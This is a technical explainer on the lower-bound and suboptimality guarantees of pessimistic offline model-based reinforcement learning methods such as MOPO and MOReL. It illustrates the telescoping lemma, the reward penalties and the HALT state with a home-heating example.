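# Lower-bound guarantees of pessimistic offline model-based reinforcement learning

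## What does a lower-bound guarantee promise, and why does learning from fixed data need one?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must instead produce a policy, a rule for choosing actions, using only a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. This approach is most appealing in fields such as medicine and driving, where records are plentiful and experiments can hurt people.

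One way to use the records is to build a simulator from them, called a dynamics model, and train the policy inside it. Training tends to exploit the simulator's errors, producing a policy that does better in the simulator than it would in reality. MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, and the later COMBO counter this with pessimism, lowering the estimated value of behaviour whose consequences the data do not establish. Each comes with a theorem that a policy's pessimistic value is no higher than its true expected return, or exceeds it by no more than a stated error.

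### The setting

Once an hour, a home heating controller reads the indoor and outdoor temperatures, which together make up the state s, and picks a boiler setting, the action a. An hour later the house is in a new state s', which depends on s, a, and chance (wind, an open door). The controller also receives a reward r(s,a), which is high when the rooms are comfortable and the fuel bill is small. A Markov decision process (MDP) formalizes this kind of problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and a transition distribution P(s'|s,a) that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the next state doesn't depend on anything earlier.

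A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of rewards, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

The value function V^π(s) is the same sum starting from state s. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 every hour forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so if rewards lie between −1 and 1, every return lies between −10 and 10. The examples below stay within that range.

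The occupancy of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair, ρ^π(s,a) = Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a). The policy's return is the sum of r(s,a) weighted by occupancy. Occupancies add up to 1/(1 − γ), so some authors multiply them by 1 − γ to get a probability distribution. Occupancy matters because a model's error at a state-action pair affects the estimate of a policy's return only to the extent that the policy visits that pair.

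The dataset in the example is last winter's log, a list of records (s, a, r, s'). The old thermostat that produced it is the behaviour policy, π_b. The log's coverage of another policy is the extent to which it contains the state-action pairs (s, a) that policy would visit. The old thermostat never left the boiler off on a freezing night, so the log has poor coverage of any policy that does.

### How training in a model goes wrong

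Fitting a dynamics model P̂(s'|s,a) usually means choosing the model that makes the recorded next states most probable. With a handful of distinct states, this is done by counting. If the house was still warm an hour later in 30 of 40 records of the same state-action pair, the estimated probability is 0.75. With continuous states, a neural network maps each state and action to the mean and spread of a bell curve over next states, even for pairs that were never recorded. For an unrecorded pair such as leaving the boiler off in deep frost, it extrapolates, perhaps from mild autumn nights, and predicts a slightly cool house and a large saving.

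Let Ĵ(π) be the return of policy π in the model, J(π) its true return and e(π) the model's error, so that Ĵ(π) = J(π) + e(π). Maximising Ĵ favours a high e as much as a high J. The optimiser passes over good actions that the model underrates and is drawn to bad actions that it overrates. As a result, even a model that is right on average over all policies tends to overestimate the return of the policy that is chosen, an effect called model exploitation. If the model wrongly predicted that a house would stay warm without heating, an agent that could experiment would leave the boiler off once, find the house freezing and correct the model. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) points out that in the offline setting the model cannot be corrected through exploration.

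Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. They analysed a plain procedure: sample state-action pairs from some exploration distribution ν, fit the best model to the transitions observed, and plan in it. They count costs. In terms of return, their theorem for the resulting policy π̂ and any comparison policy π' reads

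J(π̂) ≥ J(π') − ε_plan − ½ [c(π̂) + c(π')] · H · ε_model

ε_plan is how far the planner fell short of π' inside the model. ε_model is the model's average error on ν, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between true and predicted probabilities. The factor H = γR/(1 − γ)² converts an error per step into an error in return, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. c(π) is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often π visits a pair (as a normalised occupancy) to how often ν does.

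The strength of the guarantee depends largely on the ratios. With γ = 0.9 and rewards from −1 to 1, H is 180. Suppose the model is good, with ε_model = 0.01. If both policies visit each pair exactly as often as it appears in the data, both ratios are 1 and the allowance for model error is 1.8, on a scale of returns that spans 20. If π̂ instead spends a fifth of its time on a pair that makes up a thousandth of the data, its ratio is 200 and the allowance is about 181, which is wider than the whole range of returns, so the theorem no longer rules out any outcome.

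Ross and Bagnell regard the ratio for the comparison policy as unavoidable, since no method can be expected to match a policy that visits states with little data. The real drawback is the ratio for the learned policy. It is unknown until planning is over, and planning increases it by favouring thinly explored regions where the model overestimates the return. If π̂ reaches states that the data-collecting policy never visits, the ratio is infinite and π̂ can be, in their words, "arbitrarily worse" than the policy that supplied the data. With bounded rewards the loss cannot exceed the range of returns, so "arbitrarily" means that a small average error on the data does not guarantee a loss well below that range. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) cites this result as the reason planning in a model learned from fixed data needs a safeguard.

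The 2012 paper removes c(π̂) from the bound by repeatedly running the learned policy on the real system, adding the results to the data and refitting the model. In tests on a simulated helicopter, this iterative method learned to hover with every exploration distribution tried, given enough rounds, whereas the one-shot procedure did well with only one of three. An offline agent cannot use this method because it cannot collect new data.

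Results in practice are better than the worst case. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested MBPO, an algorithm that trains on short rollouts in a learned model with no penalty for model error. They used the D4RL benchmark, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. On data from a single half-trained policy for a hopping robot, MBPO scored 4.9, against 29.0 for imitating the data. On a varied dataset for the same robot, saved while training a policy, it scored 49.8 against 11.8 for imitation, though its results varied widely between runs. Unguarded planning can therefore do much better than imitation when the data are varied, but worse when they are narrow. A low score alone does not prove that the policy exploited the model's errors, since narrow data also produce a poor model. The learning curves recorded by Kidambi and colleagues are stronger evidence.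 On three of four simulated robots, the real return of an unguarded method could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of further optimisation in the model. Until then, the method had often matched the model-free methods of the time.

### Three different promises

Since Ĵ can lie far above J, the natural remedy is to optimise a lower bound on return instead. This is a number L(π), computed from the data and the model, with L(π) ≤ J(π) for every policy π. The bound must hold for every policy at once because the optimiser uses the values of L to choose among them. A bound that holds for any one policy fixed in advance may still fail for a few others, and the optimiser can exploit those failures just as it exploits errors in the raw model. Yu and colleagues prove an exact lower bound, assuming a known upper limit on the model's error at every state and action. Kidambi and colleagues prove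 an approximate one, L(π) ≤ J(π) + ε, where ε depends on how well the learned starting distribution and the trusted part of the model match reality. Subtracting ε from L(π) gives a true lower bound.

A lower bound can be correct but useless. Suppose the new heating policy would earn 7, the old thermostat earns 5, and the bound on the new policy is −10. The bound is correct, but −10 is the lowest possible return, so the owner could have stated it without any data. Only a bound above 5 would justify replacing the thermostat. If L is −10 for every policy, maximising L also can't help the owner choose between them.

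A suboptimality bound makes a different promise: the learned policy π̂ is at most so much worse than a comparison policy π', often the optimal one. To get it from a lower bound one needs a second ingredient, a limit w(π') on how far L lies below the truth at the comparison policy. If π̂ maximises L, then

J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π') ≥ J(π') − w(π')

The first step is the lower bound, the second holds because π̂ is the maximiser, and the third is new. If the optimiser is imperfect, the bound loosens by a further term at the second step. With pessimism, the gap depends on w only at π', and no longer on the model's error at π̂, which ruined the bound for plain planning. The data must still cover π' for w(π') to be small, a requirement that Ross and Bagnell thought unavoidable. However, a suboptimality bound does not establish how good π̂ is. A policy within 1 of the optimum is still poor if the optimum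 is −8, and the user normally knows neither J(π') nor w(π').

Safe improvement over the behaviour policy is the case π' = π_b, where the learned policy does at least as well as whatever produced the data, up to a small error. π_b is the easiest policy to match because the dataset covers it best. Yu and colleagues argue that the error term at π_b should be small because the model learned from data that π_b generated, but they do not prove it. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, given enough independent trajectories from π_b, the shortfall is at most a planning error plus a sampling error that vanishes as the data grow, with high probability over the draw of the dataset. According to the survey by He, COMBO has a safe-improvement guarantee, and a later method, ARMOR, is meant to provide the same guarantee relative to any reference policy the user names.

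A method can satisfy one of the three promises without satisfying all of them. An agent that exactly copies the old thermostat only just satisfies safe improvement, and it provides no lower bound. A constant L of −10 satisfies the first promise and neither of the others. A policy proven to improve on π_b may still be unfit for use if π_b was unfit. The lower bound is the most direct of the three for deciding whether to switch a new policy on, because it is the only one stated as a number on the scale of returns. It helps only if it is close enough to the true return and its conditions hold.

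### Two ways to measure a model's error

All of these results need a measure of how far P̂(·|s,a) is from P(·|s,a) at a given state-action pair. Suppose that after a certain setting on a certain night, the house will be at 20 degrees with probability 0.9 and at 10 degrees with probability 0.1. The model assigns these outcomes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no outcome. Here it is 0.2, which is the difference for both "20 degrees" and "10 degrees". Ross and Bagnell instead add up the absolute differences, which gives twice as much, 0.4.

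The 1-Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. If each distribution is a heap of sand, it is the smallest total of sand moved times distance needed to turn one heap into the other. Here 0.2 of the probability has to move 10 degrees, so the distance is 2 degrees. If the colder outcome were 19 degrees, the Wasserstein distance would be 0.2 degrees, while the total variation distance would still be 0.2. The two distances differ most for a deterministic system. If the house will be at exactly 20 degrees and the model predicts exactly 19.9, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, while the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 degrees.

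The theorems need a bound on the error in expected value, which is the difference between the average of V^π(s') under the model and under the true dynamics. If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, values lie between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ), and the error is at most 2R_max/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance. Yu and colleagues use the constant R_max/(1 − γ), which is correct only if total variation is defined to be twice as large as it is here. They treat the two definitions as equal. Kidambi and colleagues include the factor of 2.

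A bound based on the Wasserstein distance requires a Lipschitz value function, not just a bounded reward. Lipschitz means that the value changes by at most some constant L_v per unit of distance between states. The error is then at most L_v times the Wasserstein distance. L_v can be huge. For example, if a house's pipes burst at zero degrees, the value drops steeply between +0.1 and −0.1 degrees. Yu and colleagues consider the Lipschitz condition generally impossible to verify in the offline setting and prefer total variation unless there is prior knowledge of the environment. However, total variation penalizes a slightly wrong prediction as much as a very wrong one.

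### Where the ideas came from

Earlier algorithms also tracked where a model could be trusted, but they did so to encourage exploration of unfamiliar states and actions. E³, by Kearns and Singh, and R-MAX, by Brafman and Tennenholtz, are designed for agents that can experiment. Both separate known state-action pairs, which the agent has tried often enough to model accurately, from unknown ones. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) lists both among the algorithms that learn near-optimal behaviour in a finite MDP from a polynomial number of samples.

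R-MAX is optimistic about state-action pairs it has too little data on. Strehl and Littman describe the standard construction in *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In the model, an unknown pair leads back to itself forever with the maximum reward of 1, so its value is 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. The planner therefore directs the agent toward the pair, which either turns out to be as good as assumed or is visited until the agent has enough data to correct the model. This optimism is safe because acting on a mistaken estimate produces the data that corrects it. The same paper coined the phrase "know what it knows" for learners that must either predict accurately or decline to predict, and it gave such a learner for environments whose dynamics are linear in a known set of features. The linearity assumption made the learner's confidence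 trustworthy.

A second line of work uses confidence intervals, which put a margin of error around each estimate instead of labeling it known or unknown. Yu and colleagues credit the admissible confidence interval to Strehl and Littman's *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (2008). They extend it slightly, to environments with randomness, and use it for the error estimate that MOPO relies on.

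An algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset can't correct an optimistic guess about a state-action pair by trying it, so it has to be pessimistic instead. Kidambi and colleagues observe that earlier algorithms with known and unknown regions had not used them to encourage pessimism. MOReL does this by ending a simulated rollout in the worst outcome when it reaches an unknown pair. MOPO, developed at the same time, continues the rollout and subtracts from each reward an amount proportional to the model's estimated error.

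## Why does penalising reward by model error give a lower bound?

MOPO subtracts λu(s,a) from each reward r(s,a), where u(s,a) is an upper limit on the model's error at that state-action pair and λ is a constant that converts prediction error into a loss of return. Yu and colleagues prove that, for a suitable λ, every policy's return in the model with these reduced rewards, called a pessimistic MDP, is at most its return in the real environment. They write the error in a policy's return as a sum of single-prediction errors, then replace each one with λu.

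Suppose a house has an old boiler and an untried heat pump, and the controller chooses once which to run from then on. The hour of the choice earns nothing. The boiler, the "safe" choice, earns 0.5 in every later hour. The model predicts that the heat pump, the "risky" choice, will work and earn 1 in every later hour. In reality, it works with probability 0.4 and otherwise breaks down permanently and earns 0. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in every hour after the first is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The boiler's return is 4.5 both in the model and in reality, while the heat pump's is 9 in the model but only 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 in reality. A controller that maximises the return in the model therefore picks the heat pump, the worse choice.

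### The telescoping lemma

Let V^π be the value function of policy π in the true environment. The value error of a single prediction is the difference between the average value of the next state under the model and under the true dynamics:

G^π(s,a) = E_P̂[V^π(s')] − E_P[V^π(s')]

The telescoping lemma states that the error in the policy's return is the sum of these single errors, weighted by how often the policy visits each pair in the model:

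Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ Σ ρ̂^π(s,a) G^π(s,a)

The sum is over all state-action pairs, and ρ̂^π is the occupancy of π under the model. The lemma is an equality that holds however inaccurate the model is.

To prove it, imagine running π partly in the model and partly in reality. The model generates the first j next states, and the real environment generates all the later ones. Call the expected return of this mixed run W_j. With j = 0 the whole run is real, so W₀ = J(π). As j grows, W_j approaches Ĵ(π), because everything after step j counts for at most γʲ times the range of returns. The total error is therefore a sum of small changes, each of which moves the switch one step later:

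Ĵ(π) − J(π) = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + (W₃ − W₂) + …

Now compare W_j with W_{j+1}. Both runs use the model up to state s_j, so they reach each s_j and a_j with the same probabilities and collect the same rewards on the way. After s_{j+1}, both runs use the real environment, where the expected return is V^π(s_{j+1}). The only difference is that the real environment generates s_{j+1} in W_j and the model generates it in W_{j+1}. Discounting gives

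W_{j+1} − W_j = γʲ⁺¹ E[G^π(s_j,a_j)]

where s_j and a_j come from a rollout in the model. Adding these terms over all j, and collecting the visits to each pair into the occupancy, gives the lemma.

In the example, the model is wrong about only one transition. A working heat pump has value 10 and a broken one has value 0. The expected value after this transition is 10 under the model and 0.4 × 10 = 4 in reality, so G is 6. The policy visits this pair once, at the start, so by the lemma the error in return is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which matches the difference between the two returns, 9 − 3.6.

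Yu and colleagues adapted the lemma from *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2018). Luo and colleagues compare their argument to one that Kakade and Langford used for the difference between two policies in a single environment. The original lemma weights the errors by the occupancy in the real environment and uses the model's value function, while MOPO's version weights them by the occupancy in the model and uses the true value function. Both versions hold because the proof works for any two dynamics with the same rewards, but they suit different agents. The agent of Luo and colleagues can act in the real environment, so it can sample real states, and it can compute the model's value function by simulation. An offline agent can't sample the states that a new policy would visit in the real environment, but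 it can generate as many rollouts in the model as it needs. The drawback of MOPO's version is that the true value function is unknown.

Luo and colleagues also wanted a lower bound that holds for every policy and every model, but judged it "rather difficult, if not impossible" to build one that an algorithm could optimise. They instead used a bound that holds near a reference policy, and their algorithm updates it with new data collected by the latest policy. Yu and colleagues need neither the reference policy nor the new data, but only because they assume a known limit on the model's error everywhere.

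### Replacing the unknown value function

Since V^π is unknown, so is G^π. Yu and colleagues therefore replace V^π by the worst function in some class that is sure to contain it. Let F be a set of functions that assign a number to each state. The distance that F defines between two distributions is the largest difference between the averages that any function in F has under them:

d_F(P̂, P) = the largest value of |E_P̂[f(s')] − E_P[f(s')]| over all f in F

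Distances of this form are called integral probability metrics. Assumption 4.2 in the MOPO paper is that, for some number c, V^π/c belongs to F for every policy π. Then |G^π(s,a)| is at most c times d_F at every state-action pair. The assumption is essential because a class without the value function may contain no function that reveals the error. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, restate the inequality for an arbitrary set of functions F, but it does not hold in general in that form.

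Yu and colleagues give three choices of F:

- If F contains all functions with values between −1 and 1, d_F is the total variation distance, up to a factor discussed below, and c is a limit on the size of the value function.
- If F contains all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance between states, d_F is the 1-Wasserstein distance and c is the Lipschitz constant of the value function.
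- If F contains the functions of norm at most 1 in a space built from a kernel, which is a measure of similarity between states, d_F is the maximum mean discrepancy and c is a limit on the norm of the value function.

A larger class makes Assumption 4.2 more likely to hold, but it also makes the distance larger and harder to bound. Total variation, which Yu and colleagues prefer, is the hardest of the three distances to estimate from samples. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) shows that, under mild conditions, sample estimates of the Wasserstein distance and the maximum mean discrepancy converge to the true distance as the samples grow, but the corresponding estimate of total variation does not. Two samples of a continuous quantity such as temperature almost never share an exact value, so they look as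 if they come from entirely different distributions even when they come from the same one.

Assumption 4.3 concerns the penalty itself. A function u is an admissible error estimator if

d_F(P̂(·|s,a), P(·|s,a)) ≤ u(s,a) for every state s and every action a

An admissible u must be at least as large as the model error at every state-action pair, including pairs that the dataset doesn't contain. For total variation, the constant u = 1 is always admissible because the distance can't exceed 1, but this penalty is the same for every action and so large that the resulting bound is useless. Yu and colleagues assume that an oracle supplies a useful u. Their implementation instead uses a heuristic based on an ensemble of neural networks, for which they claim no guarantee.

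### The lower bound

The bound now takes three steps. The lemma, rearranged, expresses the true return as a sum over rollouts in the model. Replacing G^π by its absolute value can only lower that sum, and replacing the absolute value by c·u can only lower it further:

J(π) = Σ ρ̂^π(s,a) [r(s,a) − γG^π(s,a)]

≥ Σ ρ̂^π(s,a) [r(s,a) − γ|G^π(s,a)|]

≥ Σ ρ̂^π(s,a) [r(s,a) − γc·u(s,a)] = L(π)

With λ = γc, the last line is the return of π in an MDP that has the model's transitions and the reward r − λu. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can optimise this return, because only the reward has changed. The condition on u does not depend on the policy, so the bound holds for all policies at once.

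In the example, values lie between 0 and 10, so c = 10 and λ = 9. The model predicts that the heat pump will work with probability 1, but the true probability is 0.4, so the total variation distance is 0.6. The model's prediction for the boiler is correct, and the boiler's u is 0. The table shows the penalised values when the estimate of the heat pump's error is correct and when it is too low.

| Choice | Return in the model | True return | Penalised, u = 0.6 | Penalised, u = 0.1 |
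|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (boiler) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Risky (heat pump) | 9 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

With u = 0.6, the penalised value of the heat pump is 9 − 9 × 0.6 = 3.6, which equals the true return, and the controller picks the boiler. The bound is exact here because the model's error moves probability from the worst possible outcome to the best possible one, which is the case that c allows for. With u = 0.1, which understates the model's error, the penalised value is 8.1. This is more than twice the true return, so it is not a lower bound, and the controller wrongly picks the heat pump.

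A false bound can still lead to the right choice. With u = 0.55, the heat pump would score 4.05, which is above its true return but below the boiler's 4.5, so the controller would correctly keep the boiler. If the heat pump instead worked with probability 0.9, its return would be 8.1 and the model's error only 0.1. An estimate of u = 0.6 would still be admissible and the bound would hold, but the penalised value would remain 3.6. The controller would then keep the boiler and give up 8.1 − 4.5 = 3.6 of return.

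Admissibility can be relaxed if the lower bound is loosened by a known amount. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025), which concerns weaning patients off devices that support the circulation, adapts the MOPO theorem to an estimator u for which the true error can be as large as C·u + ε, where C is a constant factor and ε is an additive slack. The gap between the model's return and the true return is then at most C times MOPO's usual penalty, plus γcε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, a slack of 0.01 lowers the bound by 0.9 on a scale of returns from 0 to 10. With γ = 0.99, the same slack lowers it by 99 on a scale from 0 to 100, which leaves almost nothing of the guarantee. Computing the lower bound also requires knowing C and ε, or upper limits on them.

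### A factor of two in the constant

The constant c = 10 was correct because the rewards in the example lie between 0 and 1. When rewards can be negative, Yu and colleagues' formula, c = R_max/(1 − γ), can give a value that is too small by a factor of two, because they treat two definitions of total variation as equal.

For functions with values between −1 and 1, the difference between a function's averages under two distributions is largest when the function is +1 wherever the first distribution gives more probability and −1 wherever the second does. That difference is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which Sriperumbudur and colleagues call the total variation. It is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

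A hand calculation, which is a check and not a published correction, shows the effect. Suppose a broken heat pump earns −1 in every later hour instead of 0, perhaps because it floods the cellar. R_max is still 1, so the formula still gives c = 10 and λ = 9. The true return of the heat pump is now 0.4 × 9 − 0.6 × 9 = −1.8. The model's prediction of 9 and the total variation distance of 0.6 are unchanged, so the penalised value is still 3.6. This exceeds the true return by 5.4, so it is not a lower bound, even though the error estimate is exactly right. If the boiler earned 0.3 an hour, for a return of 2.7, the controller would pick the heat pump.

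Doubling c to 20 gives λ = 18 and a penalised value of 9 − 18 × 0.6 = −1.8, which is the true return. Keeping c = 10 and letting u bound the sum of absolute differences, which is 1.2 here, gives the same result. With the ordinary definition of total variation, the general formula is c = (highest reward − lowest reward)/(1 − γ), which equals R_max/(1 − γ) if the lowest reward is 0.

The abstract theorem is unaffected because it uses only d_F and doesn't mention total variation. Other statements of the result avoid the problem. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, take rewards between 0 and 1 and use half the sum of absolute differences, which matches the constant in the heating example. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the telescoping argument with the full sum of absolute differences.

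### What the theorem promises about the learned policy

Theorem 4.4 in the MOPO paper adds a suboptimality bound for the policy π̂ that maximises L. Write ε_u(π) for the sum of u over the rollouts of π in the model, weighted by occupancy. The theorem states that for every policy π

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λε_u(π)

The proof follows the general argument for suboptimality bounds, with the last step worked out:

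J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂), by the lower bound

≥ L(π), because π̂ maximises L

= Ĵ(π) − λε_u(π), by the definition of L

≥ J(π) − 2λε_u(π), because Ĵ(π) is at least J(π) − λε_u(π)

The last line uses the telescoping lemma in the opposite direction from the first. The lemma limits how far the model can overestimate or underestimate a policy's return. The factor of 2 appears because the model may already underestimate π's return by λε_u(π), and MOPO then subtracts another λε_u(π), whatever the sign of the model's error.

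The loss can be almost that large. Suppose the model gives the heat pump a probability of 0.5 of working, the true probability is 0.7, and a broken pump again earns 0. The model's return is 4.5 and the true return is 6.3. The error u is 0.2, so the penalty is 1.8 and the penalised value is 2.7. If the boiler earns slightly more than 0.3 an hour, its return is slightly above 2.7 and MOPO keeps it. The controller then gives up almost 3.6, twice the penalty, even though u is exact, so no factor smaller than two would be correct in general.

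Planning without a penalty also gives a doubled error term, but for a different reason. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from using the model's optimal policy is at most the model's error on the truly optimal policy plus its error on the chosen policy. If both errors have the same limit, their sum is at most twice that limit. In MOPO's theorem, both error terms are for the comparison policy π.

More recent methods reuse this argument. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a multiple of u where it treats the model as reliable, and the largest possible value everywhere else. The second penalty requires no error estimate because the loss from model error cannot exceed the largest possible value. The suboptimality bound again contains a factor of 2, which the paper attributes to the same kind of telescoping sum.

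Yu and colleagues also state their theorem in terms of an error budget δ. Let π^δ be the best policy in the real environment among those with ε_u(π) ≤ δ. Then J(π̂) ≥ J(π^δ) − 2λδ. As δ increases, more policies qualify, so J(π^δ) cannot fall, but the subtracted term 2λδ grows. The algorithm doesn't need to choose δ because the inequality holds for every δ, including the one that gives the largest lower bound. In the original example, the boiler has ε_u = 0, so the theorem guarantees at least 4.5. For the heat pump with u = 0.6, it guarantees only 3.6 − 10.8 = −7.2, which is uninformative because no return in that example is below 0.

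### How large the penalty becomes

For rewards between 0 and 1, λ = γ/(1 − γ). This coefficient grows with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter to the return. The last column of the table gives the error at which the penalty cancels the highest possible reward, so a policy with this error at every step has a penalised return of at most 0.

| γ | Highest return | λ | Error that cancels a reward of 1 |
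|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | 1000 | 999 | 0.0010 |

At γ = 0.99, a total variation distance of about 0.01 is enough to cancel the maximum reward. If rewards run from −1 to 1, the corrected λ is 198. The suboptimality bound is stricter. It guarantees that π̂ falls short of a comparison policy by at most 10, on a scale from 0 to 100, only if 2 × 99 × ε_u is at most 10, so ε_u can be at most about 0.05. Over an effective horizon of 100 steps, this allows an average error of about 0.0005 per step.

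The penalty is large because a single wrong transition can lose all future reward, as it does when the heat pump breaks. If an error can occur at every step, the total penalty grows with the square of the effective horizon. The same growth appears in the simulation lemma, an older result that assumes the same bound on the model's error for every state-action pair. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the lemma to Kearns and Singh.

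Lobel and Parr show that the simulation lemma is too pessimistic over long horizons. Its usual proof counts an error of size d at every step as if each could misplace a fresh share of probability, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They derive the largest error that is actually possible. With exact rewards between 0 and 1 and a total variation distance of at most d everywhere, it is

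1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d))

At γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, this formula gives 49.7 and the older one gives 99. At d = 0.02, this formula gives 66.4 and the older one gives 198, which is nearly twice the range of returns.

MOPO avoids some of this excess if u varies from state to state. Lobel and Parr use an example with two states to prove that their bound is exact. The good state earns 1 forever and the bad one earns 0 forever, but the model wrongly moves from the good state to the bad one with probability d at each step. If u is 0.01 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, where the model is right, MOPO's total penalty for γ = 0.99 is also 49.7. If u is 0.01 in both states, the total penalty is 99. MOPO's penalty depends only on the current state and action, not on the reward already lost to earlier errors, so MOPO keeps subtracting after the rollout has lost all the reward it can.

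Knowledge of the environment could justify a smaller λ. Adding the same number to every value leaves G^π unchanged, so λ can be based on the difference between the highest and lowest values. If a cold house always warmed up again within a few hours, that difference might be 3 instead of 10, and λ would be 2.7 instead of 9. But Assumption 4.2 covers every policy, including one that switches the heating off for good once the house is cold. Under that policy, one unexpectedly cold hour can lose all future reward, so the smaller λ is safe only if the optimiser can't choose such a policy. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues tune λ as a free parameter instead of deriving it.

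### What else the proof requires

The telescoping lemma assumes that the model and the real environment have the same reward function. If the agent also learns the rewards, the model's return contains a further error of at most ε_R/(1 − γ), provided no predicted reward is off by more than ε_R. This bound grows only in proportion to the horizon. At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in every reward changes the return by at most 0.1, whereas a total variation distance of 0.01 in every transition can change it by 0.9, by the usual formula.

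Yu and colleagues suggest treating the reward as part of the next state, so that u bounds the error in both together. But under total variation, a deterministic prediction of 0.81 for a reward that is always 0.80 already gives the maximum distance of 1. Subtracting a separate upper bound on the reward error from the predicted reward also preserves the lower bound, with a much smaller penalty.

Exact optimisation matters only for Theorem 4.4, since L(π) ≤ J(π) holds however well or badly π is trained. L is an average over all possible rollouts in the model, so an estimate from finitely many has sampling error, which more rollouts can reduce.

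Finally, the rollouts must begin where the real policy would begin and continue indefinitely. The proof shows what to do if they stop after h steps. At that point the mixed run has return W_h, and its remaining part is the true value of the state reached. This value is unknown, but it can't be lower than V_min, the value of receiving the lowest reward forever. Therefore

J(π) ≥ E[ Σ γᵗ (r(s_t,a_t) − λu(s_t,a_t)) for t from 0 to h − 1 ] + γʰ V_min

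where the expectation is over rollouts in the model. The result is valid for any h but weak for a small one. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a rollout of five steps can never establish a return above 4.9 out of 100, and it takes 459 steps before the assumed worst case accounts for less than 1 per cent of the range. The rollouts need not all stop after the same number of steps. They can also stop wherever the model ceases to be reliable, as they do in MOReL.

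## Why does stopping rollouts in unknown regions give a lower bound?

MOPO's theorem needs an upper limit on the model's error at every state-action pair, while MOReL needs one only in the region where the model can be trusted. When a simulated rollout leaves that region, MOReL ends it and assigns the remainder the worst return the environment could produce, so the estimate for that part can't be too high.

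### The detector and the HALT state

Kidambi and colleagues combine a dynamics model with an unknown state-action detector. The detector marks a pair (s,a) as known if the total variation distance between P̂(·|s,a) and P(·|s,a) is guaranteed to be at most α, a tolerance set in advance, and as unknown otherwise. The model may still be accurate at an unknown pair, because the label depends on the guarantee. A pair can become known through more data near it, or through a state description that helps the model generalise better, such as one based on physics.

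The bound can be false if the detector marks a state-action pair as known when the model is inaccurate there. Marking an accurate pair as unknown only loosens the bound. The definition requires the model to be accurate on every pair marked as known, but the detector used in the experiments, a threshold on the disagreement between four neural networks, does not guarantee this.

The pessimistic MDP adds one state, HALT, to the model. It keeps the model's predictions and rewards at known pairs. An unknown pair leads to HALT with certainty, and HALT leads only to itself, with a reward of −κ at every step. R-MAX uses the same construction, but with the maximum reward in place of the penalty. MOReL then runs an ordinary planner in the pessimistic MDP. The theory assumes that the planner finds a policy whose value in this MDP is within ε_plan of the best.

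If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, setting κ = R_max gives HALT a value of −R_max/(1 − γ), the return from receiving the lowest reward forever. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, this value is −100. No policy can do worse in the real environment, so the bound holds without any information about the unknown region. A larger κ would keep the bound valid but loosen it, and a smaller one could make it invalid. If the lowest possible reward is known to be higher than −R_max, HALT can give that reward instead.

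The paper is inconsistent about the reward at the unknown pair itself. Its text gives −κ, but its formula gives r(s,a) there and −κ only once the rollout is in HALT. Both versions are safe if the reward function is known, as Kidambi and colleagues assume. If the agent must also learn the rewards, −κ is the better choice, because the predicted reward at an unknown pair is as doubtful as the predicted next state.

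### The two inequalities and their proof

Let L(π) be the return of π in the pessimistic MDP with κ = R_max. Let ρ₀ be the true distribution of starting states and ρ̂₀ the estimated one. The hitting time T is the first step at which π takes an unknown pair in the real environment, and it is infinite if that never happens. Theorem 1 of the MOReL paper states that, for every policy π,

L(π) ≤ J(π) + ε

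L(π) ≥ J(π) − ε − [2R_max/(1 − γ)] E[γᵀ]

where ε = [2R_max/(1 − γ)] D_TV(ρ₀, ρ̂₀) + 2γR_max α/(1 − γ)²

The guarantee is approximate because L(π) may exceed the true return by up to ε. The guarantee would hold without the second inequality, which keeps the bound useful by limiting how far L(π) can fall below the true return.

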